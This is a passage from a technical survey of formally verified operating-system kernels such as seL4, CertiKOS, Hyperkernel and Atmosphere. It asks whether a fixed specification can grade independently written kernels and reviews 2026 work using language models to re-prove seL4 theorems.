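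The claim does not cover programs that get stuck by making a call with no defined result. An internal primitive may leave some calls undefined, such as removing a thread from an uninitialized queue, and two implementations may then behave differently. This is harmless inside a kernel whose own code provably never makes those calls. But user programs can make any system call, so a grader would have to check that the system-call interface defines a result for each one.

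Implementation independence gives a grader a stronger guarantee than seL4's nondeterministic specification can. Anything proved about a program from the interface alone holds on every kernel that passes, and the program gives the same results on all of them. Like seL4's deterministic specification, implementation independence also removes the free choices in which a single-processor kernel could encode a secret.

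But this leaves the implementer less freedom. The specification of *palloc* requires it to allocate the first free page. An allocator that keeps free pages in a list and hands out the most recently released one fails for the same reason as the free list in the identifier example. It might pass if the grader compared only system calls. Ordinary programs use virtual addresses, which hide the physical page numbers, so a state relation could match the two kernels' pages even though their numbers differ. Gu and colleagues accept that a deep specification could be nondeterministic if no whole program could observe the choice, but they leave that case for future work.

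### Adding more processors

On a machine with several processors, the result of a call can depend on what other processors do in the meantime. *Certified Concurrent Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2018) handles this with a global log, which records every operation on shared data as an event. A replay function computes the current state from the log. For example, if the log shows that 2, 3 and 5 were added in that order to an empty queue, the next removal returns 2 and leaves 3 and 5.

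The proof then focuses on one processor and represents everything else, including the hardware scheduler, as an environment context, a function that takes the log so far and returns the next outside events. For any fixed environment context, the chosen processor's run is deterministic, so the team could verify its code with much the same methods they would use for a sequential program.

Each concurrent interface includes a rely condition, which limits the environments in which the code must work, and a guarantee, which limits what the code itself may do. The rely condition is needed because correct code would fail in some environments. For example, if another processor takes a lock and never releases it, no lock implementation can let the next processor acquire it. Proofs about two processors can be combined if each one's guarantee implies the other's rely condition.

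### Swapping a ticket lock for an MCS lock

A lock lets only one processor at a time use some shared data. CertiKOS has two implementations of the same lock interface, and they are the best small-scale test of whether an implementation can change without changing the specification.

The ticket lock stores the next ticket number, *t*, and the number now being served, *n*. To acquire the lock, a processor takes the value of *t* as its ticket and adds 1 to *t* in a single atomic instruction, then reads *n* repeatedly until *n* equals its ticket. To release the lock, the processor adds 1 to *n*.

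At the atomic interface, acquiring the lock is a single event, *acq*, and releasing it is another, *rel*. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, two processors each try to call functions *f* and *g* while holding the lock. If both counters start at 0, the run goes as follows:

| What happens in the ticket lock | t | n | Event at the atomic interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor 1 takes ticket 0 | 1 | 0 | |
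| Processor 2 takes ticket 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Processor 2 reads *n* and keeps waiting | 2 | 0 | |
| Processor 1 reads *n* and stops waiting | 2 | 0 | |
| Processor 1 marks the lock as held | 2 | 0 | 1.acq |
| Processor 2 reads *n* again | 2 | 0 | |
| Processor 1 calls *f* | 2 | 0 | 1.f |
| Processor 2 reads *n* again | 2 | 0 | |
| Processor 1 calls *g* | 2 | 0 | 1.g |
| Processor 1 adds 1 to *n* | 2 | 1 | 1.rel |
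| Processor 2 reads *n* and stops waiting | 2 | 1 | |
| Processor 2 marks the lock as held | 2 | 1 | 2.acq |

The interface reduces twelve events to five. It hides tickets and waiting from the code above it and exposes only the order in which processors held the lock and what they did with it.

The team proved this in two stages. They first showed that the C code produces exactly the events in the left column, with *t* and *n* computed from the log rather than read from memory. They then showed that each such log corresponds to one with only the atomic events. This second stage needs two facts about the lock:

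- **Mutual exclusion.** Only the processor whose ticket equals *n* can hold the lock, and no two waiting processors have the same ticket. The counters eventually overflow and return to 0, but tickets stay unique as long as the machine has fewer than 2³² processors.
- **Freedom from starvation.** The rely condition requires every holder to release the lock in fewer than *k* steps and the scheduler to run every processor at least once in *m* steps. The waiting loop then ends within *k* × *m* × (number of processors) steps. With *k* = 10, *m* = 8 and four processors, that is 320 steps.

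According to Gu and colleagues in 2019, the first version of the loop had an overflow bug. It waited while *n* was less than the processor's ticket, rather than while the two were different, and it passed all their tests. But if a processor draws ticket 0 just after the counter overflows, while the lock is still serving ticket 4,294,967,295, then *n* is not less than 0, so the processor enters at once even though another one holds the lock. The code therefore did not satisfy the atomic specification, and they could not complete the proof.

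The MCS lock, named after its inventors John Mellor-Crummey and Michael Scott, keeps waiting processors in a linked list. Each processor atomically adds its own record to the end and then watches a flag in that record until the previous holder clears it. A ticket lock becomes slow when many processors are waiting, because they all read the same variable. The MCS lock avoids this, but releasing it is more complicated because a new processor may have joined the list without yet linking itself to the one in front, and the holder then has to wait for that link.

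None of the reasoning about tickets applies to this design. The team had to write new intermediate specifications and prove both mutual exclusion and freedom from starvation again, this time for a release operation that also contains a loop. Gu and colleagues' line counts for 2018 show the size of the work:

| | Ticket lock | MCS lock |
|---|---|---|
| C and assembly source | 74 | 287 |
| Specifications, including intermediate ones | 615 | 1,569 |
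| Proofs of invariants | 1,080 | 2,299 |
| Proofs about the code | 1,173 | 1,899 |
| Simulation proofs, including about 1,500 lines on starvation | 2,296 | 3,049 |

The MCS lock took about 7,200 lines of proof, 1.6 times as many as the ticket lock. Nothing above the atomic interface had to change. The shared queues have 780 lines of proof, and a second kind of lock, which puts waiting threads to sleep, has 1,784. Both rely only on *acq* and *rel*, so their proofs hold with either the MCS lock or the ticket lock. By contrast, seL4's scheduler redesign required repairs in much of the kernel.

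The substitution is an easy case, though. The same team wrote the interface and both locks, and the interface exposes very little, since a lock's only abstract state is who holds it. The interface also doesn't specify speed, the main reason to prefer an MCS lock. Removing leftover calls to functions that existed only for the proof cut the verified ticket lock's time from 87 processor cycles to 35.

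Unlike two sequential modules, the two locks can also behave differently. Suppose the hardware switches from processor 1 to processor 2 just after processor 1 starts acquiring the lock. With the ticket lock, processor 1 may already have its ticket and will go first. With the MCS lock, it may still be preparing its record, so processor 2 can join the list ahead of it. The atomic interface allows both orders. With several processors, refinement guarantees that each implementation stays within the permitted set of logs, but two correct kernels may give different results on the same hardware schedule. A property that holds for every permitted log is still safe to rely on.

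The concurrent theorem also states that every log of the real system is related by R to some log of the specification. R is part of the theorem's statement, whereas the proof's author can choose seL4's state relation freely. If R linked every log to every other, the theorem would be almost worthless, so the grader would have to decide which events may disappear or change. For example, the grader could let ticket events disappear but should preserve characters sent to a screen.

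### Size, effort and reuse

*CertiKOS* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) first presented mC2, a concurrent kernel that extends the earlier sequential one. Its code and proofs are split into more than 30 very small layers, each adding one feature (Reid, *CertiKOS*, 2019).

| | Sequential kernel with virtualisation | mC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 37 | More than 30 |
| C and assembly | About 3,000 lines | 6,500 lines |
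| Specification | Not reported | 450 lines for system calls, 943 for the hardware, 5,249 for other kernel functions |
| Proof | Not reported | About 40,000 lines of definitions, lemmas and invariants, and 50,000 of proof scripts for concurrency |
| Effort | 13 person-months | 2 person-years beyond the sequential kernel |

The 13 person-months consist of 9.5 for the basic kernel, 2 for linking it and generating the executable, and 1.5 for adding virtualisation. The team continued to develop the sequential kernel, and by 2019 they put its total at 2 person-years. By that estimate, mC2 took 4 person-years in total, or about 135 lines of code per person-month, roughly twice the rate of seL4's original proofs.

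Gu and colleagues suggest that seL4's undivided specifications made its invariants more complex and so created more work. This is plausible, but comparing the two projects doesn't prove it. The CertiKOS team started with CompCert, which gave them a formal definition of C and a verified compiler. Their kernel also has no equivalent of seL4's capability revocation, which accounted for many of seL4's hardest invariants.

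Better evidence comes from four variants of the sequential kernel. To add virtualisation, the team inserted nine layers between process management and interrupt handling. A variant that runs trusted programs inside the kernel's own address space took another half a person-month, as did the last variant, for embedded devices. To make the embedded variant, they removed the top 12 layers and virtual memory, so that thread management sat directly on physical memory management. The operations now at the top needed no new specifications. The layers can therefore be rearranged with little work, at least by their designers. But the four kernels share most of their code, so they show that the interfaces suit several uses, not that they suit several independent implementations.

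### Which interfaces could a different kernel use?

The 37 layers of the virtualisation variant fall into six groups:

| Group | Layers | What the interfaces describe |
|---|---|---|
| Physical memory | 4 | A table of pages and the rule for allocating them |
| Virtual memory | 7 | x86 page tables, then a map for each process |
| Threads | 10 | Saved registers, thread records, queues and the scheduler |
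| Processes | 4 | Messages, user registers, starting and ending processes |
| Virtualisation | 9 | AMD's control blocks and nested page tables |
| Traps | 3 | System-call arguments, page faults and the system calls |

Interfaces within a group can differ widely in how much of the implementation they reveal. Thread queues, for example, have at least two specifications. In one, each thread record contains the numbers of the previous and next threads, as the C structure does. The team made this version resemble the code so that the first proof would be easy. In the more abstract version, a queue is a list of threads.

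Suppose another kernel stores each queue in an array of 64 slots, with a starting position and a length. The sequential kernel has 64 thread records and each belongs to at most one queue, so the array is always big enough. The state relation for the abstract version requires the occupied slots, read in order from the starting position, to equal the list. Removing the first thread returns the entry at the starting position and advances that position by one, so the remaining entries equal the rest of the list. The array can therefore implement the abstract queue. It fits the linked version badly because the kernel would have to simulate pointers that it doesn't store.

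This kernel's developer would discard the interfaces that describe linked records, prove the array directly against the abstract queue, and keep the scheduler's proof above it. The developer would still have to implement the mC2 queue operation that removes a thread from the middle, which in an array means shifting the later entries. They would also have to supply any other operations on thread records that the discarded layers passed to the layers above.

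The top interface in a group is generally the most useful to an outsider, and those below it mostly reflect how one team divided up the proof. Many kernels have locks, abstract queues and process page maps. Any kernel could reuse the page allocator's interface if its developers are willing to allocate the first free page.

A kernel divided into modules differently from CertiKOS would benefit much less from CertiKOS's layer interfaces. For example, it might keep a process's messages, memory map and scheduling data in one record and update them together. Those interfaces separate these data and hide each kind from the others, so the new kernel could not implement the interfaces one at a time. Its author could still use the locks and the proofs about the hardware, but would otherwise have to prove the kernel correct against the system-call interface alone.

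### The system-call interface as a target

The main theorem for mC2 compares any program running on the top interface with the same program linked to the kernel and running on a model of x86 multicore hardware. The intermediate layers are not part of the theorem's statement, so a grader could fix the top interface and the hardware model and let the candidate kernel's author choose any layers in between, or none.

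The target would be small, since the top interface is less than a tenth the size of seL4's abstract specification. A reviewer would also have to read the definitions it uses, such as those of the abstract state and the replay functions, and the 943 lines that describe the hardware. Together these are still far shorter than the code and proofs they replace.

One reason for the small size is that the kernel does less. Gu and colleagues list 29 calls, of which 15 control virtual machines. The others start and stop processes, send and receive messages, put threads to sleep and wake them, and read or write characters. Some of the 29 are specific to one processor architecture, such as the two that read and write x86's model-specific registers. Moving the kernel to another architecture, as a later project did with a CertiKOS variant on RISC-V, requires a different hardware model and probably a different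 interface.

The theorem also restricts how a candidate may schedule threads. The machine model in the 2018 work does not allow preemption, so a thread keeps its processor until it yields or goes to sleep. The proof that a yielding thread eventually runs again assumes that every other thread gives up the processor after finitely many steps. A candidate that used a timer to interrupt threads would allow interleavings that the model does not cover. A candidate with a different cooperative scheduler is more likely to fit, because the interface for a single thread treats the scheduler as part of the environment and mainly requires it to be fair.

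A new kernel that replaced most of CertiKOS's layers could still reuse more of its proofs by keeping two interfaces. CertiKOS's guide to the code released in 2018 identifies these as the places where proofs of the whole machine join the kernel's own layers. They are the bottom interface, where the team connected a single processor's view to the multicore hardware, and the boundary between layers that manage all the threads on a processor and layers that see only one. Most of the general theorems are reusable, but the last steps at each boundary depend heavily on the definitions of mC2's own interfaces. A candidate could use the proofs unchanged if it kept these interfaces, but otherwise its developers would have to prove several difficult results about concurrency again.

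### CertiKOS and seL4 as targets

The two projects suit different candidates.

| | seL4 | CertiKOS (mC2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices left to the kernel | Next thread, order of revocation, hardware identifiers | None within a primitive; the order of events across processors varies |
| State relations | One large relation for each refinement step | Many small ones, one for each change of data representation |
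| Processors | One | Several |
| Preemption of threads | Yes | No |
| Language of the main theorem | C, with a separate check of the binary | x86 assembly |
| Proofs | Public, rechecked after every change | Released in 2018, with full source on request |

A single large state relation is harder to work with than several small ones, but it imposes no internal structure on the kernel. An author who rearranges everything between the system calls and the hardware has to write a single large relation for either target. Small relations help only an author who keeps some of the existing interfaces, and each interface kept is another specification the candidate must satisfy exactly.

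Concurrency is the clearest reason to choose CertiKOS, since seL4's specification covers only a single core and can't be used to grade a multicore candidate. But the mC2 proof assumes that all processors see atomic operations in one common order, and x86 processors offer a slightly weaker guarantee, called total store order. Gu and colleagues expect their proofs to remain valid under total store order because the kernel synchronises its memory accesses properly, but they had not yet proved this.

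CertiKOS also has a simpler link between source code and machine code. The team adapted CompCert into CompCertX, which compiles one module at a time and extends the proofs about its C code to the compiled assembly. CompCertX also let them verify assembly routines that C cannot express, such as the thread switch, and link them with the compiled code. The assembler that produces the final machine code is still unverified, as are the boot loader, the first stage of initialisation and some drivers.

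A candidate kernel written in C would have to stay within the dialect that CompCertX accepts. Functions in one layer cannot modify another layer's local variables, so a function cannot pass the address of a local variable to a lower layer to be filled in, as C programs commonly do. seL4's parser has a similar but broader restriction.

With the assembly-level theorem, a proof about a Rust candidate could start from the compiled code and ignore Rust altogether, but the output of an ordinary Rust compiler would not fit the theorem's assembly model without further work. The model covers only part of 32-bit x86, gives each function's stack frame its own block of memory, and keeps return addresses in a special register that real processors don't have.

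The state of the released proofs may matter more than any of these differences. The 2018 guide specifies Coq 8.4, a version first released in 2012. Checking all of mC2 took about three days on an eight-core machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, and a single step in one proof took more than 11 hours. The general toolkit still depended on some of mC2's own specifications, though the team was working to remove that dependence. A grader could keep Coq 8.4 as its fixed checker, but every candidate's author would then have to write proofs for that version and its libraries. Moving to the current version, Rocq, would require repairing a very large body of proofs before the first candidate could be graded.

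## Has a reimplementation been verified against an earlier kernel's specification?

Nobody appears to have proved that an independently written kernel meets an earlier kernel's unchanged specification. Several projects have done part of this. In the nearest one, in 2019, a team rebuilt a version of CertiKOS for a different processor and verified it with an automatic solver, without using the old Coq proofs.

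### CertiKOS and Komodo on a new processor

In *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues (2019) studied what it takes to automatically verify systems that were not designed for it. They chose two security monitors, which are very small kernels that mainly isolate the programs running on them. One was a single-processor version of CertiKOS, and the other was Komodo, which manages enclaves on Arm processors. An enclave is a program whose memory even the operating system cannot read. Komodo's developers had verified it with Dafny, a language whose tools pass most of the proof work to a solver.

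The team's framework, Serval, starts from an interpreter for the processor's instructions. The interpreter simulates the processor when it runs on ordinary numbers, but it can also run on symbols that stand for any number, producing formulas that describe every possible result of the code. A solver then searches for a case in which the code and the specification disagree. If no such case exists, the proof is finished and nobody has to write it by hand. But every loop in the code needs a fixed limit, because the interpreter might otherwise never stop.

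For each system, a developer writes a functional specification f_spec, an invariant RI, and an abstraction function AF that converts an implementation state into a specification state. If the code takes state c to f_impl(c), Serval checks that

RI(c) ⟹ RI(f_impl(c)) and

RI(c) ∧ AF(c) = s ⟹ AF(f_impl(c)) = f_spec(s).

This is the step condition of forward simulation, except that the state relation must be a function, as in Daum and colleagues' stronger theorem for seL4.

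A toy program in the Serval paper shows how easily such a specification can include details of one implementation. The program replaces the number in register a0 with its sign (1, 0 or −1) and uses register a1 as scratch space. The example specification gives the right value for a0, but it also requires a1 to end up as 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others. A different program could compute every sign correctly and still fail because it left another value in a1. Nelson and colleagues point out that a more abstract specification could accept any value in a1.

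### What changed in CertiKOS

This version of CertiKOS has only three calls. *Get_quota* returns a process's memory allowance, *spawn* creates a child process and *yield* passes control to the next process. Processes cannot send each other messages, and the monitor never reclaims memory. This version is much smaller than mC2, which has 29 calls, but the team still changed *spawn* in two ways.

The original *spawn* loaded a program file into the new process. Its specification treated loading as having no effect, so it did not count the memory that loading actually used against the quota. The Coq proof did not expose the mismatch because the CertiKOS team had trusted the loading code without verifying it. Nelson and colleagues moved loading into an unprivileged library. A new kernel that correctly counted the memory used by loading would have failed if graded against the original specification.

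The other change was to how child processes get their numbers. If each process may have up to N children, process p owns the numbers from N × p + 1 to N × p + N. With N = 3, process 2 owns 7, 8 and 9. The original monitor assigned these in order, so a child with number 9 could tell that its parent already had two other children. CertiKOS's security theorem allowed this leak because it did not restrict what a parent reveals to a new child. In the rebuilt version, the parent chooses the child's number and the monitor only checks that the parent owns it. A kernel that refined the original specification would have had to reproduce the leak.

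The team had more freedom below the interface. CertiKOS isolates processes with page tables, but the new version gives each process one continuous region of physical memory and uses a RISC-V protection unit to enforce the boundary. The new version also keeps all process records in a single array, while CertiKOS spreads them over several layers. It is therefore closer to the new-design kernel than to the same-design one. A library makes up for the changes to *spawn*, so existing applications only need recompiling.

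The original functional specification was written in Coq and Serval's specifications are written in a language called Rosette, so the team wrote a new one using the original as a guide. The two specifications cannot be equivalent, because *spawn* now behaves differently.

The security specification survived better. Noninterference, in CertiKOS, means that a process behaves as though it were alone on the machine. The original theorem compares two runs that look the same to process p, and each step of a run may include any number of actions by other processes between p's *yield* and its next turn. Serval cannot express "any number". But the CertiKOS team had derived the theorem from three properties of single actions:

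- if p acts in two states that look the same to it, the resulting states look the same to it;
- if another process acts, nothing that p can see changes;
- if p regains control in two states that look the same to it, the resulting states look the same to it.

Nelson and colleagues proved these three properties for their version. They also proved a different noninterference specification, from an earlier tool called Nickel, and found the leak through process numbers by doing so.

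### Komodo, and what the two ports cost

Komodo's developers wrote an unverified prototype in C before producing their verified version in structured assembly. The Serval team ported the prototype because it was easier to understand and reuse. The prototype had no remote attestation, which lets an enclave prove its identity to a remote party, and could not add memory to a running enclave. The port lacks both features, so it could not have met Komodo's full specification.

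The hardware forced another difference. Page tables have two levels on Komodo's Arm processor and three on RISC-V, so the port needed an extra call to create the third level. Instead of a virtual address, the two calls that map memory now take a page table and the position of an entry, so the monitor doesn't have to search through three levels. A kernel interface's specification can therefore need changes when the processor changes, even if the kernel does the same job.

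Komodo's noninterference theorem also involves an unlimited number of actions, and Komodo had no single-action version, so the team proved Nickel's specification instead and compared the two on small test cases. Both prevent the operating system from learning the contents of a completed enclave's memory. Komodo's theorem would allow a call that overwrites enclave memory with zeros, though Komodo's functional specification rules it out. Nickel's specification forbids such a call directly. There may be other bugs that only Komodo's theorem excludes. Nelson and colleagues write that they have "no simple answer" to the question of which bugs each of their noninterference specifications prevents.

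| | CertiKOS port | Komodo port |
|---|---|---|
| C and assembly | 1,988 lines | 2,310 lines |
| Functional specification | 124 lines | 445 lines |
| Abstraction function and invariant | 438 lines | 439 lines |
| Security properties | 297 lines | 578 lines |
| Time to check refinement | 92–138 seconds | 275–309 seconds |
| Time to check security | 33 seconds | 477 seconds |
| Effort to port and verify | About 4 person-weeks | About 4 person-weeks |

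The Coq development for the same version of CertiKOS has roughly 200,000 lines of specification and proof. Serval reduced the work, but an outsider would need longer than the four weeks the team took. The team could reuse the designs, code and specifications of both systems, and it had already spent a year on an earlier approach that could not handle assembly. It also had to add special rules to Serval for simplifying formulas, because neither refinement check finished within two hours without them.

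The checks run on the compiled binary, at three compiler optimisation levels, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They do rely on Serval's RISC-V model, Rosette and the solver, which together are a much larger trusted base than the small core of Isabelle or Coq. While testing their model, the team found that the real processor let any program read its performance counters, which could carry secrets between processes. The port therefore saves and restores the counters whenever it switches processes.

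### One specification, two compilers

A smaller experiment in the same work comes closer to grading independently written code. Linux accepts small programs in an instruction set called BPF and runs them inside the kernel. For speed, it translates each BPF instruction into machine instructions, with a separate compiler for each kind of processor. The Serval team wrote one interpreter for BPF and used it to check the compilers for RISC-V and 32-bit x86, which other people had written. The check required each BPF instruction and its translation to produce matching results when started from matching states.

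The RISC-V compiler had nine bugs and the x86 compiler had six. Linux's extensive tests had not caught any of them. The developers accepted fixes to the compilers, and the specification did not change.

This worked because a BPF instruction has the same meaning whichever compiler translates it, and because the solver could check each instruction separately. A kernel call, by contrast, depends on state that thousands of earlier calls may have shaped. The experiment also covered only arithmetic and logic instructions, and the team translated the compilers from C into Rosette by hand.

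For Keystone, another security monitor, the team wrote a specification from its own understanding of the design and informally compared the code with it by eye. Keystone let an enclave create further enclaves inside itself, which the specification did not allow. Keystone's developers changed the code, making this one of the few cases here in which a disagreement led to a change in the implementation.

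### Hyperkernel and the two verifications of xv6

Two years before Serval, *Hyperkernel* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, 2017) adapted the interface of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, so that a solver could check a kernel against a specification automatically. Nelson and colleagues verified 50 system calls and other entry points into the kernel.

One call they altered is *dup*. Unix programs refer to open files by number, and *dup* gives a file a second number. In xv6, the kernel looks through its table for the first free number. Course notes also titled *Hyperkernel* explain that a solver would have to consider every point at which that search could end. In Hyperkernel, the program proposes a number and the kernel checks only whether it is free. If 0, 1 and 2 are in use, *dup* returns 3 in xv6, while a Hyperkernel program has to ask for 3. The call that opens a file changed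 in the same way.

This is the "lowest free" rule from the identifier example, with the choice moved out of the kernel. The CertiKOS port did the same with process numbers, for secrecy. Both changes make the kernel easier to specify, but programs written for the old interface then need a library or must be changed. Hyperkernel is therefore a precedent for fitting an interface to a verifier, but it had no formal specification of xv6 to keep unchanged.

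Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6 itself, covering its 6,657 lines of C and assembly and keeping the original interface. xv6 runs on several cores, accepts interrupts inside the kernel, and was not designed for verification. Apart from fixing 11 bugs, they made only minor changes, such as disabling some unsafe debugging code for students. The finite interface was evidently a requirement of Hyperkernel's solver-based method, not of kernel verification in general.

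AI agents helped write the proofs and the intermediate specifications. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, which also cover use of the machine model and several user programs. The two researchers laid out the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

Here the code stayed fixed and the specification was new, which is the reverse of grading. One theorem could still serve as a target for other kernels, because it doesn't involve xv6's internal data. Under this theorem, if a user types *echo hello world*, the system may print only *hello world* or one of certain error messages on the console.

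The theorem would be a weak requirement, though, because it limits what the system may print without requiring it to print anything. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover whether one process's data can leak to another. It follows from stronger results, but those describe xv6's own functions and invariants and apply to one particular binary.

### Kernels that resemble seL4

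Rust programmers have written several kernels with designs like seL4's, so these are natural candidates for verification against its specification. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists a hobbyist kernel called Rux with capabilities "similar to seL4". Rux's last recorded change was in December 2019, and having similar capabilities doesn't mean it has the same binary interface. reL4, another Rust project, is meant to be compatible with seL4 and would be the most relevant of these kernels. Ten searches in late 2026 found no published account of reL4, so it is unknown whether anyone has connected it to seL4's Isabelle specification.

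safeL4 is less closely related to seL4 than its name might suggest. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rust kernel that runs in the same address space and processor mode as the programs it protects. Rust's type rules keep the programs apart, and a capability is a Rust reference. On a Raspberry Pi, accessing a kernel object through a system call in seL4 took 379 processor cycles, including 139 for switching between user and kernel mode. safeL4 replaces these system calls with function calls, and its basic operations ran 1.9 times as fast as seL4's on average.

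That design fundamentally conflicts with seL4's abstract specification, which covers malicious programs as well as correct ones. Programs inside safeL4's protected domains must be written in safe Rust, and their isolation depends on the compiler rejecting any that are not. Xu and colleagues also run programs in other languages in ordinary user mode, but a grader would need a different model of what programs can do inside the protected domains.

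### Atmosphere's new specification

*Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent example of a kernel of this kind whose developers wrote their own specification. It is a capability microkernel written in Rust and verified with Verus, a tool that uses Rust's ownership rules to simplify the formulas it sends to a solver.

The kernel has about 6,000 lines of executable code and 20,100 lines of specification and proof. Of the latter, 2,900 lines describe what the system calls do, which is close to the 3,000 lines in the early form of seL4's abstract specification. The whole project took less than two and a half person-years, of which one and a half went into the verified parts. A complete check takes under 20 seconds on a laptop.

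The team produced about 330 verified lines per person-month, five times the rate of the original seL4 proofs. Its year and a half of work is well below the 4.3 person-years estimated earlier for a new C design graded against seL4's specification. The kernels differ too much for a precise comparison, but the figures help explain why a team might prefer to write a new specification. A team that does so can choose a newer verifier and adjust the kernel, specification and proof to fit one another.

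Atmosphere also has features that seL4's specification cannot describe. It runs on several processors, with a single lock that lets only one of them run kernel code at a time. It groups processes into containers with guaranteed shares of memory and processor cores, and the team designed the system-call specifications to make it possible to prove that isolated containers do not affect one another.

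That aim influenced how the kernel manages memory. Proving that one container cannot exhaust another's memory requires a specification that accounts for every page. Chen and colleagues argue that if Rust freed memory automatically, the specification could not track all of it and the results of memory calls would become nondeterministic. Their kernel therefore allocates and frees its objects explicitly, and they prove that it leaks no memory.

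Atmosphere's specification would be awkward to apply to another kernel. Its conditions for the call that maps memory are fairly loose: the new pages must have been free, each address must receive its own page, and everything else must stay the same. A kernel could meet them with a free list or a bitmap. But the specification compares two values of *Kernel*, the data type that Atmosphere's own code uses, and it identifies threads by their pointers. Someone would have to separate the specification from that data type before another kernel could use it.

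### AI-written kernels and a Rust copy of a proof checker

A search of research preprints on 6 December 2026 found no AI-written operating system kernel with a proof against an existing specification. The search terms centred on seL4, so the result is weaker evidence about CertiKOS, and it cannot rule out work that nobody has written up. The related work found so far has different aims. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses a language model to prove lemmas that the seL4 project had already proved. The unproved operating system in *OSFoundry* follows a written specification, but when the developers wanted a graphical interface or better performance, they patched the specification and had the agents change the system to match.

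The closest AI-era precedent comes from proof assistants, where "kernel" means the small program that checks each proof, not one that manages processes or hardware. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), the creator of the proof assistant Lean, introduces two new kernels.

The AI model Claude wrote the first, con-leche, in Lean, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. It is also fast enough for practical use, checking Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executing fewer instructions than the official kernel.

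A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, refines con-leche's checking algorithm. The verified algorithm accepts everything con-ron accepts, so the consistency result carries over to con-ron without being proved again. seL4's integrity theorem would carry over to a candidate kernel in the same way.

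con-ron shows that the whole arrangement can work: a fixed target, AI-written code in another language, and a machine-checked proof that connects them. Aeneas also fills the gap that a Rust candidate for seL4 would face in Isabelle.

However, the task was far easier than grading an operating system. con-ron is a translation, so it corresponds to the same-design kernel. A proof checker reads a file and returns a verdict. It doesn't handle interrupts, maintain page tables, or run hostile programs between its steps.

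### How often the specification stayed fixed

| Case | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS port | Two of three calls, and three security properties | *Spawn*, and the language of the specification |
| Komodo port | Most calls | Mapping calls, missing features, the security theorem |
| BPF compilers | The whole specification | Only the compilers, after bugs |
| Hyperkernel | The general design of xv6's interface | Calls that needed unlimited loops |
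| xv6 proof | The interface and nearly all the code | The specification was new |
| Atmosphere | No earlier specification | Everything was new |
| con-ron | The whole algorithm | Only the programming language |

The specification stayed fixed across several implementations or languages in only two of these seven cases, the BPF compilers and con-ron. CertiKOS's two locks and seL4's fastpath are similar, but in both, the team that owned the specification also wrote the new code. In all four, the target was small or the new code closely followed the old design.

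The teams that changed a specification usually had good reasons. RISC-V needed a third level of page tables, Serval could not express an unlimited sequence of actions, and *spawn* leaked information. None of these teams had set out to keep the specification fixed, so their changes do not show that a larger kernel would fail a test against a fixed specification. A candidate kernel's author would face similar reasons to change the specification but would not be allowed to. The leak in *spawn* would be the hardest to accept, because a kernel that fixed it would fail the test.

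## Can AI produce the proofs that this grading needs?

The earlier estimate for proving a new C design against seL4's specification was 4.3 person-years, which is probably too low. Few people would put that much work into grading one kernel, so the proposal depends heavily on how much of the proof AI can write.

Three research groups tested language models on seL4's proofs in 2026. Each group took theorems that people had already proved, removed the proofs and asked its system to write new ones, which Isabelle then checked.

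### Re-proving seL4's theorems

The simplest approach is to have a model write the whole proof in one go. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model called AutoReal-Prover to do this. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model small enough to run on an organisation's own machines, and trained it on about 200,000 steps from seL4 proofs, each with an explanation of what the step does. They tested it on every theorem in ten important files, one from each of seL4's ten kinds of proof, with up to 256 attempts per theorem. The model proved 341 of the 660 theorems (52%).

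The model had considerable help, because the prompt for each theorem contained the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. For example, one theorem states that every capability returned by a certain lookup function has an entry in a capability table. The prompt supplied the function's definition and a lemma about working through lists, so the model only had to combine them. The trained model proved 57 of the 105 theorems from the abstract invariants with such hints and 24 without them. The successful proofs were short, averaging about two steps.

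The results varied by layer:

| Proof | Theorems proved | Rate | Would a new C design need a new proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract invariants | 57 of 105 | 54% | No |
| Integrity | 47 of 84 | 56% | No |
| Confidentiality | 101 of 233 | 43% | Not if it refines the deterministic specification |
| Abstract to executable specification | 26 of 55 | 47% | Partly |
| Executable specification to C | 13 of 46 | 28% | Yes |

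The model therefore did worst on the C layer, where a new design can reuse the least. It proved 39% of the theorems from the two refinement layers and 54% of the rest.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that builds a proof one step at a time. A small model, trained on steps from existing seL4 proofs, suggests 128 next steps. Isabelle tries them, and simple rules repair some of the failures, for example by replacing a nonexistent lemma with one that has a similar name. Other tools discard a proof state if they find a counterexample to its remaining goal. The search then continues from the most promising states. If it fails, the system passes the best 16 states to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard tool for finding proofs automatically.

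The better of the two models tested, a version of Mistral-7B, proved 2,167 theorems. The paper gives the success rate as 77.6%, although its count of 692 failures implies 75.8%. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. Most successful proofs took less than ten minutes to find.

However, the theorems that the system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, because it did best on theorems with short proofs. It proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. If proof lines were a fair measure of effort, this system would reduce 4.3 person-years of work to about 2.7.

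Two problems make long proofs hard for this system. When Isabelle rejected a step with an error, by far the most common reason was that the model had named something that didn't exist in that context, usually a lemma. These mistakes made up 61% of the errors on unsolved theorems in one test set. AutoReal's hints supply the names that this system had to find for itself. The system also couldn't plan far enough ahead to finish proofs, though it could usually start them. In the other two test sets, 96% of the failed searches got more than ten steps into a proof.

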